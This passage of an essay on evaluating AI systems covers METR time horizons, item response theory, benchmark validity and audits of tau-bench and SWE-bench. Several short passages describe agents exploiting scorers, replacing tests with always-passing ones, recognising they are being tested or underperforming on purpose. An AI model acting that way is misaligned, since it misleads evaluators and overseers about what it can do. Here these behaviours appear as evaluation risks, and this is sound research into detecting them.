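Suppose one company tests this system on 15-minute tasks and reports a score of 84%, while another tests it on 8-hour tasks and reports 21%. Each percentage depends on how hard the test is, so the same system can look like two very different ones. The horizon depends much less on the test's difficulty. Anyone who knows α and β can calculate the system's expected score on 15-minute tasks, 8-hour tasks or any mixture of the two, as long as the tasks are of the same general kind.

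The 50% horizon alone doesn't determine how a system will score on shorter or longer tasks. A second system with α = 8 and β = 1.2 has the same 50% horizon of 102 minutes, but its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. It would score 96% on the 15-minute suite and 6% on the 8-hour one, and its 80% horizon is 46 minutes. A user with many short tasks would prefer it, while a user with a few very long ones would choose the first system. On METR's original data, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, close to the ratio of five in the first example.

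This method depends on the curve having the right shape. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the data closely at both ends, and results at one end can move the estimate at the other. Lewis (2026) gives a strange example in *General capability*. When he edited METR's data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on all the short tasks it had failed, its 50% horizon fell by about 25%, although its 80% horizon rose. The perfect record on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

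For similar reasons, METR cautions that the 80% horizon is not really a separate measurement. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but the suite has too few tasks to support many more parameters. METR also wanted a method that was easy to understand and quick to run, since the full analysis involves about 300,000 fits.

This suite can't be used to measure horizons at very high success rates, whichever curve is fitted. Measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

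### What METR took from item response theory

METR adapted its formula from item response theory, the exam designers' method of estimating ability and difficulty together. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. The designers estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of right and wrong answers, so nobody has to say in advance which questions are hard. A common extension also gives each question a slope, called its discrimination. On a question with high discrimination, a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success.

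The answers do not determine the scale's zero point. Adding five to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so an ability of 2.7 means nothing on its own. METR solves this by setting each task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of its human time. The system's ability is then also the logarithm of a time, and that time is its 50% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian call this capability anchoring, and cite the Lexile Framework for reading as an older example of tying an abstract ability to something outside the statistical model.

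METR's method has two other advantages over ordinary item response theory. The first is that METR can calculate each system's horizon separately. In ordinary item response theory, a task's difficulty depends on how all the systems did on it, so adding one system to the data can change another's ability estimate. The second is that METR's method needs fewer parameters, because it estimates a slope for each system instead of one for each task, and there are far fewer systems than tasks.

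The drawback is that METR's method doesn't adjust task difficulties to fit the results. If AI systems fail a 10-minute task as often as they fail most two-hour tasks, item response theory would rate the task as hard. METR's formula keeps its difficulty at 10 minutes, so the failures lower the estimate of the systems' ability instead.

Whether this matters depends on how well human time tracks difficulty for AI. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked Rein about several alternatives, such as ratings from 1 to 10, years of education, or the share of people who succeed. Rein said METR had not tried everything. He expected ratings and success shares to reflect expertise, which other benchmarks already cover, and said a success share would depend heavily on who attempts the task. He also doubted the market price of the work as a measure. In 1940, multiplying ten-digit numbers was slow work for paid human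 "computers", and someone judging by its price would have thought machines were far from doing it. Rein's objection was to price, but it also applies to human time, because those multiplications took people a long time and turned out to be easy for machines.

### What the hours refer to

A time horizon is measured in hours of human work, not the agent's running time. The hours also refer to work that people could not easily split up. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems would take one person a thousand hours, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

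The people METR timed were skilled but new to the task, like a freelancer or a new employee. To see how much familiarity matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintain the code. One fault took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. Maintainers needed less than five minutes for one issue, which involved writing simple comments in ten files, but the models never fully succeeded at it in 30 runs.

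I would not divide the 12 hours by these ratios to get a horizon in "maintainer time". The ratios come from a handful of small issues, and getting to know a codebase should take up a smaller part of a long job than of a five-minute fix. They do mean that the 12 hours are not hours of an experienced employee's work. Leaving out failures biases METR's human times in the opposite direction, so it is hard to say whether they are too long or too short overall.

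A time horizon does not measure the share of jobs an AI can do, because METR's tasks differ from real ones and some work is worth handing over only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. According to METR, doubling the horizon does not double automation, even if the AI needs help half as often, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Estimating the time saved would require data on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work themselves.

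A model's time horizon can also be very different outside software. Kwa estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### Whether equal ratios are equal steps

METR usually plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance. This spacing comes from the formula, in which the log-odds fall by the same amount each time human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with two statistical models of 26 AI systems and found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

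Their first model replaces the straight line with a flexible curve, a spline:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

One can read the function f as converting human time into difficulty for AI. It can be steep in some places and nearly flat in others, but it can never fall. All 26 systems share the same f and β, and each has its own α.

The second model uses item response theory more fully. It gives each task its own difficulty, made up of the value of f for its human time, an adjustment for its family and an adjustment for the task itself, so two 10-minute tasks can differ in difficulty. Repeated runs on the same task tend to have the same result, so the model doesn't treat six runs as six independent pieces of evidence.

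A more flexible model nearly always fits old data better, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on data not used to fit them. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this for each group. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both new models beat the straight line on all 12. The straight line, which METR had tried in its own reanalysis with one slope for all systems, itself did better than METR's published method on 11 of the 12.

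Much of the improvement comes from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than a recent figure like Opus 4.6's 12 hours. For most individual systems, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance, and the evidence for the new models comes mainly from pooling all 26 systems.

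Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing two plots alongside any set of time horizons. The first plots each task's estimated difficulty for AI against its human time and draws the function f through the points. Human time is a good guide to difficulty where f climbs steeply compared with the scatter of the points. Where f is flat, a longer horizon may be very weak evidence of what the system can do. On METR's suite, f climbs well overall but levels off between 2 and 30 minutes.

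The second plot shows how the predicted success rate at each of seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, has changed as new systems have come out. If the lines for two lengths are far apart, the difference in length has a large effect on success rates. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes run close together. When a system's horizon grows from 4 to 15 minutes, its success rate rises only a little at every length. An increase from one hour to four looks about the same on METR's graph but reflects a larger improvement.

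The paper doesn't settle why the curve would be flat there, but the way METR timed people may be part of the reason. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on 5-to-15-minute tasks, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If some tasks have longer instructions, their human times will be longer without the tasks being any harder for an AI, which could flatten the curve. A fixed delay on every task would make the curve steeper, because it would squeeze easy and hard tasks into similar times.

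Nguyen and Fithian's second model gives each system an ability score, α, that has no unit. When they stretched and shifted these scores to match METR's logarithmic scale, the scores agreed almost perfectly with METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), more closely than the second model's own time horizons did. METR fits its straight line to a system's results across all the tasks, so a local bend has little effect on it. The resulting horizon may therefore measure overall ability on the suite well but, for mid-range systems, measure human time less well. If so, the points on METR's graph are in sensible places, but the labels in minutes on its vertical axis are slightly wrong.

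Difficulty may not keep rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours, and there could be new flat or steep stretches. METR's formula would still use a straight line there, with no check that it fits. Nguyen and Fithian's plots would show a bend if systems with a wide range of abilities had attempted the new tasks.

### Lewis's argument that capability has no interval scale

Nguyen and Fithian correct the spacing of the time horizons. Lewis argues that no spacing can be right for AI capability in general.

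His argument uses a standard distinction between scales of measurement. An ordinal scale only puts things in order, like places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say "twice as much". Length and temperature in kelvins are on ratio scales, but 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10 because the Celsius scale has no true zero.

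Saying that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down requires at least an interval scale, and saying that a system has become twice as capable requires a ratio scale. Test scores usually have such a scale only as counts of marks. As measures of ability, they rank test-takers but don't show how far apart they are. If Lewis gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and a friend gets 4, Lewis has 50% more marks and is probably better at maths, but it doesn't follow that he is 50% better.

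Item response theory converts scores into abilities and assigns distances between them, but Lewis argues that those distances come from the formula. On the logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% takes the same increase in ability as going from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped curves would fit AI benchmark data about as well and give somewhat different distances. Even if the distances were right, they would measure the ability to answer those test questions, which may have no simple relation to the ability people care about.

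A time horizon is measured in human time, which has a real zero and real multiples, but capability may not be proportional to it. Lewis tests whether it is by comparing two models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than the entire earlier horizon, so if capability were proportional to the horizon, this single update would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

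He admits that choosing this pair is somewhat unfair, because the confidence intervals are very wide at that end of the scale, and on the 80% horizon the step is only 40% as large as all previous progress. But the problem does not depend on the pair. Anything that keeps doubling gains as much in its latest doubling as in all the time before, so on a steady exponential trend the last few months always contain more progress than the rest of history. Adding a constant to the horizon or multiplying it by a constant doesn't help, since neither changes the relative sizes of the gaps.

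Progress looks fairly steady if it is measured by the logarithm of the horizon instead. Lewis finds that this logarithm rises almost linearly with the percentage of METR's tasks completed, and that each additional 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. He thinks this is because the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. A child still learning multiplication might need weeks with textbooks to answer a question that a doctoral student answers in minutes, though few people would call the student thousands of times better at maths. If he is right, steady gains in an AI's ability would produce exponential growth in its time horizon. But Lewis accepts that the data fit either description of progress, steady or exponential, and that choosing between them is a matter of interpretation.

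The same doubt applies to the apparent acceleration of AI progress around 2024. METR combined very short tasks, which take people less than a minute, with longer ones. Lewis argues that long tasks separate systems more sharply because they consist of many steps. For example, a system that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 36% of 50-step tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 61%. As systems moved from the short tasks to the long ones, their horizons could have started to grow faster without any change in the underlying rate of progress. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons grew about 20% faster from 2023 to 2025, measured without the short tasks, than from 2019 to 2025, measured on the whole suite. Lewis's argument would explain this result, but so would a real acceleration in progress.

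### What an external unit is still good for

Lewis's argument is strong against the claim that AI is "getting twice as capable" every few months, but much weaker against the more modest use of the horizon as a unit people can understand. The price of a house is useful to a buyer even though a house at twice the price isn't twice as good. Similarly, someone with a self-contained two-hour programming task wants to know how likely a system is to complete it. The fitted curve estimates the success rate for tasks of that length without needing a scale of capability.

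METR's defense of the measure is similar. Kwa describes the horizon as a way to use data from people to convert a benchmark result into an intuitive comparison with humans. He thinks the growth rate matters more than any single model's horizon, and that over a wide enough range even large errors in individual horizons hardly affect it. For example, it makes little difference to the growth rate whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. "The horizon on these tasks doubled in seven months" is a claim about minutes of human work, and it can be true regardless of what one thinks about capability.

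Part of Nguyen and Fithian's result also survives the objection. Lewis would question their statement that one tenfold increase is much easier than another, because it relies on distances along a difficulty scale. The flat stretch is safer because it means that systems succeed about as often on 30-minute tasks as on 2-minute ones, which anyone can check by counting successes, without choosing a scale.

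Lewis thinks measurement can go beyond rankings, since people can often tell which of two gaps is larger. For example, the United States is less democratic than Iceland and more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly larger, though nobody can say by what factor. He also allows that AI measurement might develop as temperature measurement did, with better instruments and theory eventually producing a real scale. He expects this to be harder for AI, because it has few fixed points comparable to freezing and boiling water, and different measures of AI disagree much more than early thermometers did.

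A reader who commented on Lewis's essay suggested an approach from engineering. Engineers list the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, build a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements, and keep checking whether it works. By this standard, a time horizon is useful if it predicts something people care about, whether or not it is the true scale.

Lewis doubts that the predictions are good enough so far. He notes that coding agents changed how many programmers work, yet the horizon curve stayed on its trend through that period. If a summary is needed, he prefers economic measures such as what customers will pay for a better model, because money is at least the right unit for economic value. Another essay, *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, recommends tracking specific milestones and comparing samples of models' output side by side to show how much they have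 improved. Unlike the horizon, though, prices also depend on competition and marketing, and a list of milestones can't show that a new system is a little better than the last one.

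## Checking that the new test measures the property it names

A score can be precise and well explained and still measure something other than the property in the test's name. The first check is to read the tasks, which anyone can do before a system has attempted them. The second is to look at correlations with other tests, which often requires only published scores. The third is to read what the systems did and how the scorer graded them. This takes the most work, but it can explain results that look odd in the correlations.

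### Whether the tasks cover the construct

To check content validity, one lists the parts of the construct and counts the tasks for each.

One example is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a test from the customer-service AI company Sierra. An agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow a written company policy. Real customers often press for exceptions to the policy, but only some of the simulated ones do. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked separately at 13 airline tasks with a pushy customer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in to these customers. A company with demanding customers would learn little about this difference from the overall score.

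Tasks written for another purpose can leave gaps that are hard to notice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of maths exams that students sit without a calculator. Examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

Benchmarks leave some properties untested. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Most of the questions were about false statements or reliable performance, and none were about self-replication or evading human oversight.

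METR's tasks cover self-contained software work fairly well, but they leave out most other kinds of long task.

### Agreement with tests of the same property

If two tests measure the same property, systems that do well on one should do well on the other. Psychologists call this agreement convergent evidence. The usual measure of it is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the systems on the two tests. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

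*AgentHop* (2026) introduces a test in which agents answer questions by finding and combining evidence from scientific papers that cite one another. The test's rank correlations with seven other benchmarks, on up to 15 models each, range from 0.38 to 0.73. They are highest, at 0.67 to 0.73, for tests of reasoning and multi-step work, including GPQA's science questions and Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. They are lower for SWE-Bench Pro (0.46), a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and for BrowseComp (0.38), which tests web research.

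The apparent gap between the groups is based on very few models. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.3 to 0.8 for a correlation of 0.38 from 10 models, and about 0.3 to 0.9 for the 0.73 correlation with GPQA from 15 models. These intervals overlap so much that the true correlations could be equal.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation that disappeared when the researchers added more models. They compared tests of agent safety, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of agents' actions and labels them safe or unsafe, and AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent complies with harmful tasks. With seven models, the correlation between recognising safe records on R-Judge and behaving safely on AgentHarm was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between the two. With 18 models, it was 0.02. When the researchers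 drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation at least as strong as 0.5, positive or negative.

### Agreement with tests of other properties

A high correlation between two tests doesn't show that they measure the same property, because newer and larger models do better on almost everything. Horizons and MMLU scores both rose between 2019 and 2024, so they would correlate strongly across the models of those years even if they had nothing else in common. Discriminant evidence deals with this by showing whether a test correlates less with tests of other constructs than with tests of the same construct.

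To reduce the effect of general progress, evaluators can compare only models released around the same time or adjust for a measure of general knowledge. Wang and colleagues combined MMLU and GPQA scores into one measure, removed the part of each test's ranking that this measure predicted, and correlated what was left. General knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success on a later version of τ-bench. After the adjustment, none of the three safety tests with enough data had a detectable correlation with that success. But with 19 models, the analysis could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so weaker ones could easily exist.

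It also matters when researchers decide which tests should agree. *AgentHop* presents its low correlation with BrowseComp (0.38) as confirmation that it measures something distinct. Yet BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure information, which seems closer to what AgentHop is meant to measure than GPQA's exam questions are. A sceptic could take the same correlation as a sign that two tests that should agree do not. A prediction written before the scores came in would have settled which reading was fair.

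The time horizon has a similar problem. If it gets closer to measuring agency, as Rein thinks, it should agree more with other tests of long tasks than with question-answering tests. METR found similar horizons and doubling times on GPQA, which does not require the system to act, and this counts somewhat against Rein's view. Rank correlations among models of the same generation would be better evidence than similar growth rates.

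### The old benchmarks need the same checks

All this treats the old test as the standard, but often nobody has validated it. Bean and colleagues reviewed how well benchmark makers support their claims. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, used a language model for a first screening, and had people check the papers that remained. This left 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered the same questions about each one.

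| Practice | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the property to be measured | 78.2% |
| Definition contested, among those that gave one | 47.8% |
| Took some or all items from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Took some or all items from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar properties | 35.2% |
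| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition of what they measured. A benchmark with a contested definition can still be useful, but two tests of "harmlessness", a typical contested term, may disagree because their makers meant different things by it.

The percentages are approximate, since agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside conferences and everything since 2024. Still, if five in six papers compare models without any statistics, many of the small differences in old league tables could be due to chance.

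Bean and colleagues studied what benchmark makers wrote, while Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They grouped the 17 capability benchmarks under four concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and the 39 safety benchmarks under seven, such as bias and refusal. They dropped four benchmarks that no longer distinguished between the models and four whose results depended too much on answer format, then calculated the rank correlation between every remaining pair.

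If the labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than a reasoning benchmark does with a knowledge benchmark. Capability benchmarks mostly didn't follow this pattern. Those with different labels often correlated as strongly as those with the same label, and summarization was the only concept that was distinct from the others. The problem with safety benchmarks was that those with the same label often correlated weakly, and some pairs didn't correlate at all.

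Desai and colleagues repeated the comparison on individual answers. They fitted the Rasch model from item response theory to pairs of benchmarks, once with a single ability for both and once with a separate ability for each, and checked which version better predicted answers they had held back. They measured accuracy by AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. Using two abilities raised AUC by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so there was no more reason to separate reasoning from knowledge than to separate one reasoning test from another.

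Reasoning and knowledge may still be different abilities that developers improve at the same time. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which single-factor statistical models are meant to estimate. But a new "reasoning" test that correlates at 0.7 with an old one would probably correlate about as well with a knowledge test, so the 0.7 is weak evidence that the new test measures reasoning.

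BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, may also measure reasoning. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right response is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Across the 53 models, BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report no other bias result for a new model, so an apparent fall in bias could be an improvement in reasoning.

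The scoring method also had a large effect on agreement. Benchmarks that use a language model to grade free-form answers tended to agree with each other whatever they were supposed to measure. When Desai and colleagues separated these benchmarks from the rest, sharing this kind of grader strongly predicted agreement, and sharing a concept no longer helped predict it. So if a new test and an old one both use a language model as grader, part of any agreement between them may come from the grading.

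These results held for models from before and after October 2024. But all 56 benchmarks involve a single exchange with the model, so the study can't show whether agentic tests are any better at separating the properties they're meant to measure.

### A weak correlation: bad test or new property

Suppose a new agentic test barely correlates with SWE-bench Verified. The new test may be bad, it may measure something that SWE-bench Verified misses, or SWE-bench Verified may itself be flawed. The low correlation is consistent with all three explanations, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

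The easiest thing to check is whether each test agrees with itself. Random error pulls correlations towards zero, approximately as follows:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability here is the correlation between a test and an independent repeat of it. Two tests with a true correlation of 0.9 measure nearly the same thing, but if their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, their observed correlation will be only about 0.57. A more reliable version of the first test would restore most of the lost correlation.

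| Further evidence | Points to a bad test | Points to a new property |
|---|---|---|
| Running the test again | The order of the systems changes | The order stays much the same |
| A second test of the new property, built differently | The two disagree | The two agree |
| Reading failed runs | Systems fail because of unclear instructions or faulty scoring | Systems fail because they lack the named ability |
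| Scoring a trivial strategy | It does about as well as real systems | It does badly |
| An outcome outside the test | The score predicts nothing | The score predicts something the old one didn't |

Over-refusal is a clear case of a new property. Researchers had tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, but a model could do well on them by refusing almost everything, so they built tests of whether models also refuse harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found a pattern that a faulty test would be unlikely to produce. Models with better scores on the older tests tended to have worse scores on the new ones, as the designers would have expected. Results on the over-refusal tests also agreed with each other. Allowing separate abilities for two of these tests improved prediction by only 0.010. Doing the same for a refusal test and an over-refusal test improved it by 0.062, the largest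 gap between any two concepts.

R-Judge fails the check with a trivial strategy. Its records are 52.7% unsafe, and its headline score is F1, which combines two shares: how many of the unsafe records the model catches (recall) and how many of its "unsafe" labels are right (precision). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

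Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored below this, although all five could partly distinguish safe from unsafe records. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.70. A low correlation between R-Judge's F1 and another safety test would therefore be weak evidence about safety. The records themselves may be fine, because a score that weights safe and unsafe records equally gives the constant answer 0.5, no better than guessing.

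### Task validity and outcome validity

Agentic tests can go wrong in ways that a multiple-choice test can't. The agent works in an environment that may contain shortcuts, and the scorer has to judge code or a changed database instead of an answer letter. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to address these risks. The checklist has two main conditions. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports a pass if and only if the agent succeeded.

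| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity fails | An agent succeeds without the ability, through a shortcut | A capable agent cannot succeed, because the task is impossible |
| Outcome validity fails | The scorer passes wrong work | The scorer rejects correct work |

τ-bench has a well-known shortcut. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the rules and refuse. For these tasks, the scorer only checks that the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them. They make up 38% of the airline set, so the do-nothing agent scores higher than an agent built on GPT-4o, which tried to help the customers and scored 35%. A higher score on this set therefore doesn't necessarily mean better customer service.

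Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Some errors were small, such as an overestimate of 1.4 to 5.2% on WebArena, a test of using websites. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, the share of correct programs was about 31 percentage points too high because the scorer varied the numbers in its test data but never the data's shape or layout. On OSWorld, one leading agent's score on the browser tasks was 28 points too low because real websites had changed since the test's release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks.

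The errors reached 100% in relative terms. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs by finding the file containing the tests and replacing them with one that always passes.

An agent could do this, but the agents on the leaderboard may not have. Zhu and colleagues mostly show how wrong a score could be. Finding out how wrong the published scores are requires a closer look at what those agents did.

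### Wrong patches that pass, and right ones that fail

SWE-bench has had more of this scrutiny than most benchmarks. Programmers wrote each issue's unit tests to check one particular fix, so the tests weren't designed to judge whether thousands of different attempts are correct.

*UTBoost* (2025) added test cases and corrected the program that reads the test results. These fixes exposed 169 wrong patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and they changed 11 of the 45 positions on its leaderboard. The top scores changed little, with the leading agent's falling from 55% to 53.6%.

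*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write tests for code that the existing tests never ran. The model then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests until those patches failed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the existing tests, about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

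In one example, the correct fix converts a database password to text before passing it on. The original tests only tried passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Some programmers might call that a missed rare case rather than a failure to fix the issue. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that only the original fix could pass, but the one-in-five figure still depends on how strict the reviewer is.

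SWE-bench Verified also rejects some correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). Some tests required a specific function name that the issue never mentioned, and others checked for features that the issue didn't request.

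This makes very high scores suspicious. If 82 problems are close to impossible to solve from the issue alone, a model working only from the issue should score no higher than about 84%. Claude Mythos scored 93.9%, so it must have passed about 50 of the 82. It may have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code or seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory.

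A harder test doesn't necessarily have better scoring. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Yu and colleagues had also found that they could strengthen the tests about as often on SWE-Bench Pro as on SWE-bench Verified.

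### How audits changed τ-bench

To find faulty airline tasks in τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues searched for ones that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then read the records of the runs, and the researchers checked each suspect task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading.

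Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score is strict, counting only the tasks that an agent passes five times out of five. Part of the rise was inevitable, because removing tasks that agents fail raises the average even if the tasks are sound, so the correction's credibility depends on the hand checks.

Other auditors made different choices about what to correct or remove. *SABER* (2025) had already reported contradictory booking policies and released a corrected version. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 tasks. Sierra announced its own revision in *𝜏³-Bench*. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts changes to 29 of the 50 tasks in that revision, and argues that it corrected individual answers but left the ambiguous policy in place. Two tasks depend on the same clause, but the revised answers permit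 a workaround in one and forbid it in the other.

At least five versions of the airline test are therefore in use, and a τ-bench score means little unless the reader knows which version produced it. Scores on other tests also depend on the version. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in May, and the score of one agent running Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%.

The kind of error an audit finds depends on which results the auditors examine. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from problems that a model failed, so it mostly found correct work that the tests rejected. Yu and colleagues started from patches that passed, so they found wrong work that the tests accepted. Someone checking a new test needs to sample both passes and failures. The two kinds of error may not cancel out, because they affect different systems to different degrees.

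Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring fault in HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses, which led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Simulated users, graders and agents that notice the test

When a language model plays the customer in a test, the agent's score depends partly on that model. Caban cites a study of τ-bench's retail tasks in which agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents did worse with simulated users than with real people on hard tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones.

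Graders need checking too. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on agentic evaluation, 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers to illustrate common problems, so the share in the whole field could be lower. If a language model does the grading, people should grade a sample of the same work to see how often the model is wrong.

Agents can also behave in ways the test's makers did not plan for. They may exploit the scorer, for example by editing the tests or finding the answers online. They may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently from how they would at work, or do badly on purpose. Evaluators cannot see any of this from pass rates, so Kirgis and colleagues want them to routinely read the records of agents' actions and reasoning.

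An agent that finds a shortcut has shown ability of a kind, but the shortcut usually exists only in the test. A programmer who replaced the company's tests with ones that always pass would not have fixed the product. Reading long records to find shortcuts is expensive and usually requires a language model that makes mistakes of its own. Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting a specific behaviour in a record is much easier than doing the task, and that evaluators can compare the model's labels with human ones on records they did not use to write its instructions. Even a small sample of records is likely to reveal a fault like τ-bench's do-nothing agent.

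### Results that should stop a comparison

Any of these is a reason not to set a new score beside an old one until someone has fixed or explained the problem:

- An agent that does nothing, or gives the same answer every time, scores about as well as the systems under comparison.
- Correcting the scoring changes which system comes out ahead.
- Repeating the test moves the scores by more than the difference between the systems.
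- Many of the passes came from exploiting the scorer or from answers the system had seen in training.
- The systems took different versions of the test, and nobody has rescored them on the same one.
- Either test agrees more with tests of some other property than with tests of its own, as BBQ does.

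## Replicating the new result

A test can pass all these checks and still have a main result that is due to luck or a mistake in the analysis. Replication means trying to obtain the result again in a way that could fail. This requires a specific claim to test, and Kwa and colleagues made two in METR's original paper. They reported a level (a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and a growth rate (horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019). A later study could confirm one of these and contradict the other.

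### Five ways to repeat a result

| Attempt | What changes | What failure would show | Tolerance to fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the published analysis | Nothing | An error in the published number, or a missing step in the description | Level, almost to the last digit |
| Reanalyse the data | Statistical assumptions | The result depends on a choice that the data do not settle | Level and rate |
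| Rerun the systems | Laboratory or scaffold | The result belongs to one set-up | Rank order and level |
| Draw new tasks from the same population | The tasks, but not the recipe for making them | The result belongs to those particular tasks, or some systems had seen them | Rank order and rate; level only if the new tasks are equally hard |
| Test the claim with different tasks | Kind of task, and often the scoring | The claim is narrower than its wording | Rate |

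The attempts become harder down the table, and a failure becomes harder to explain because more has changed.

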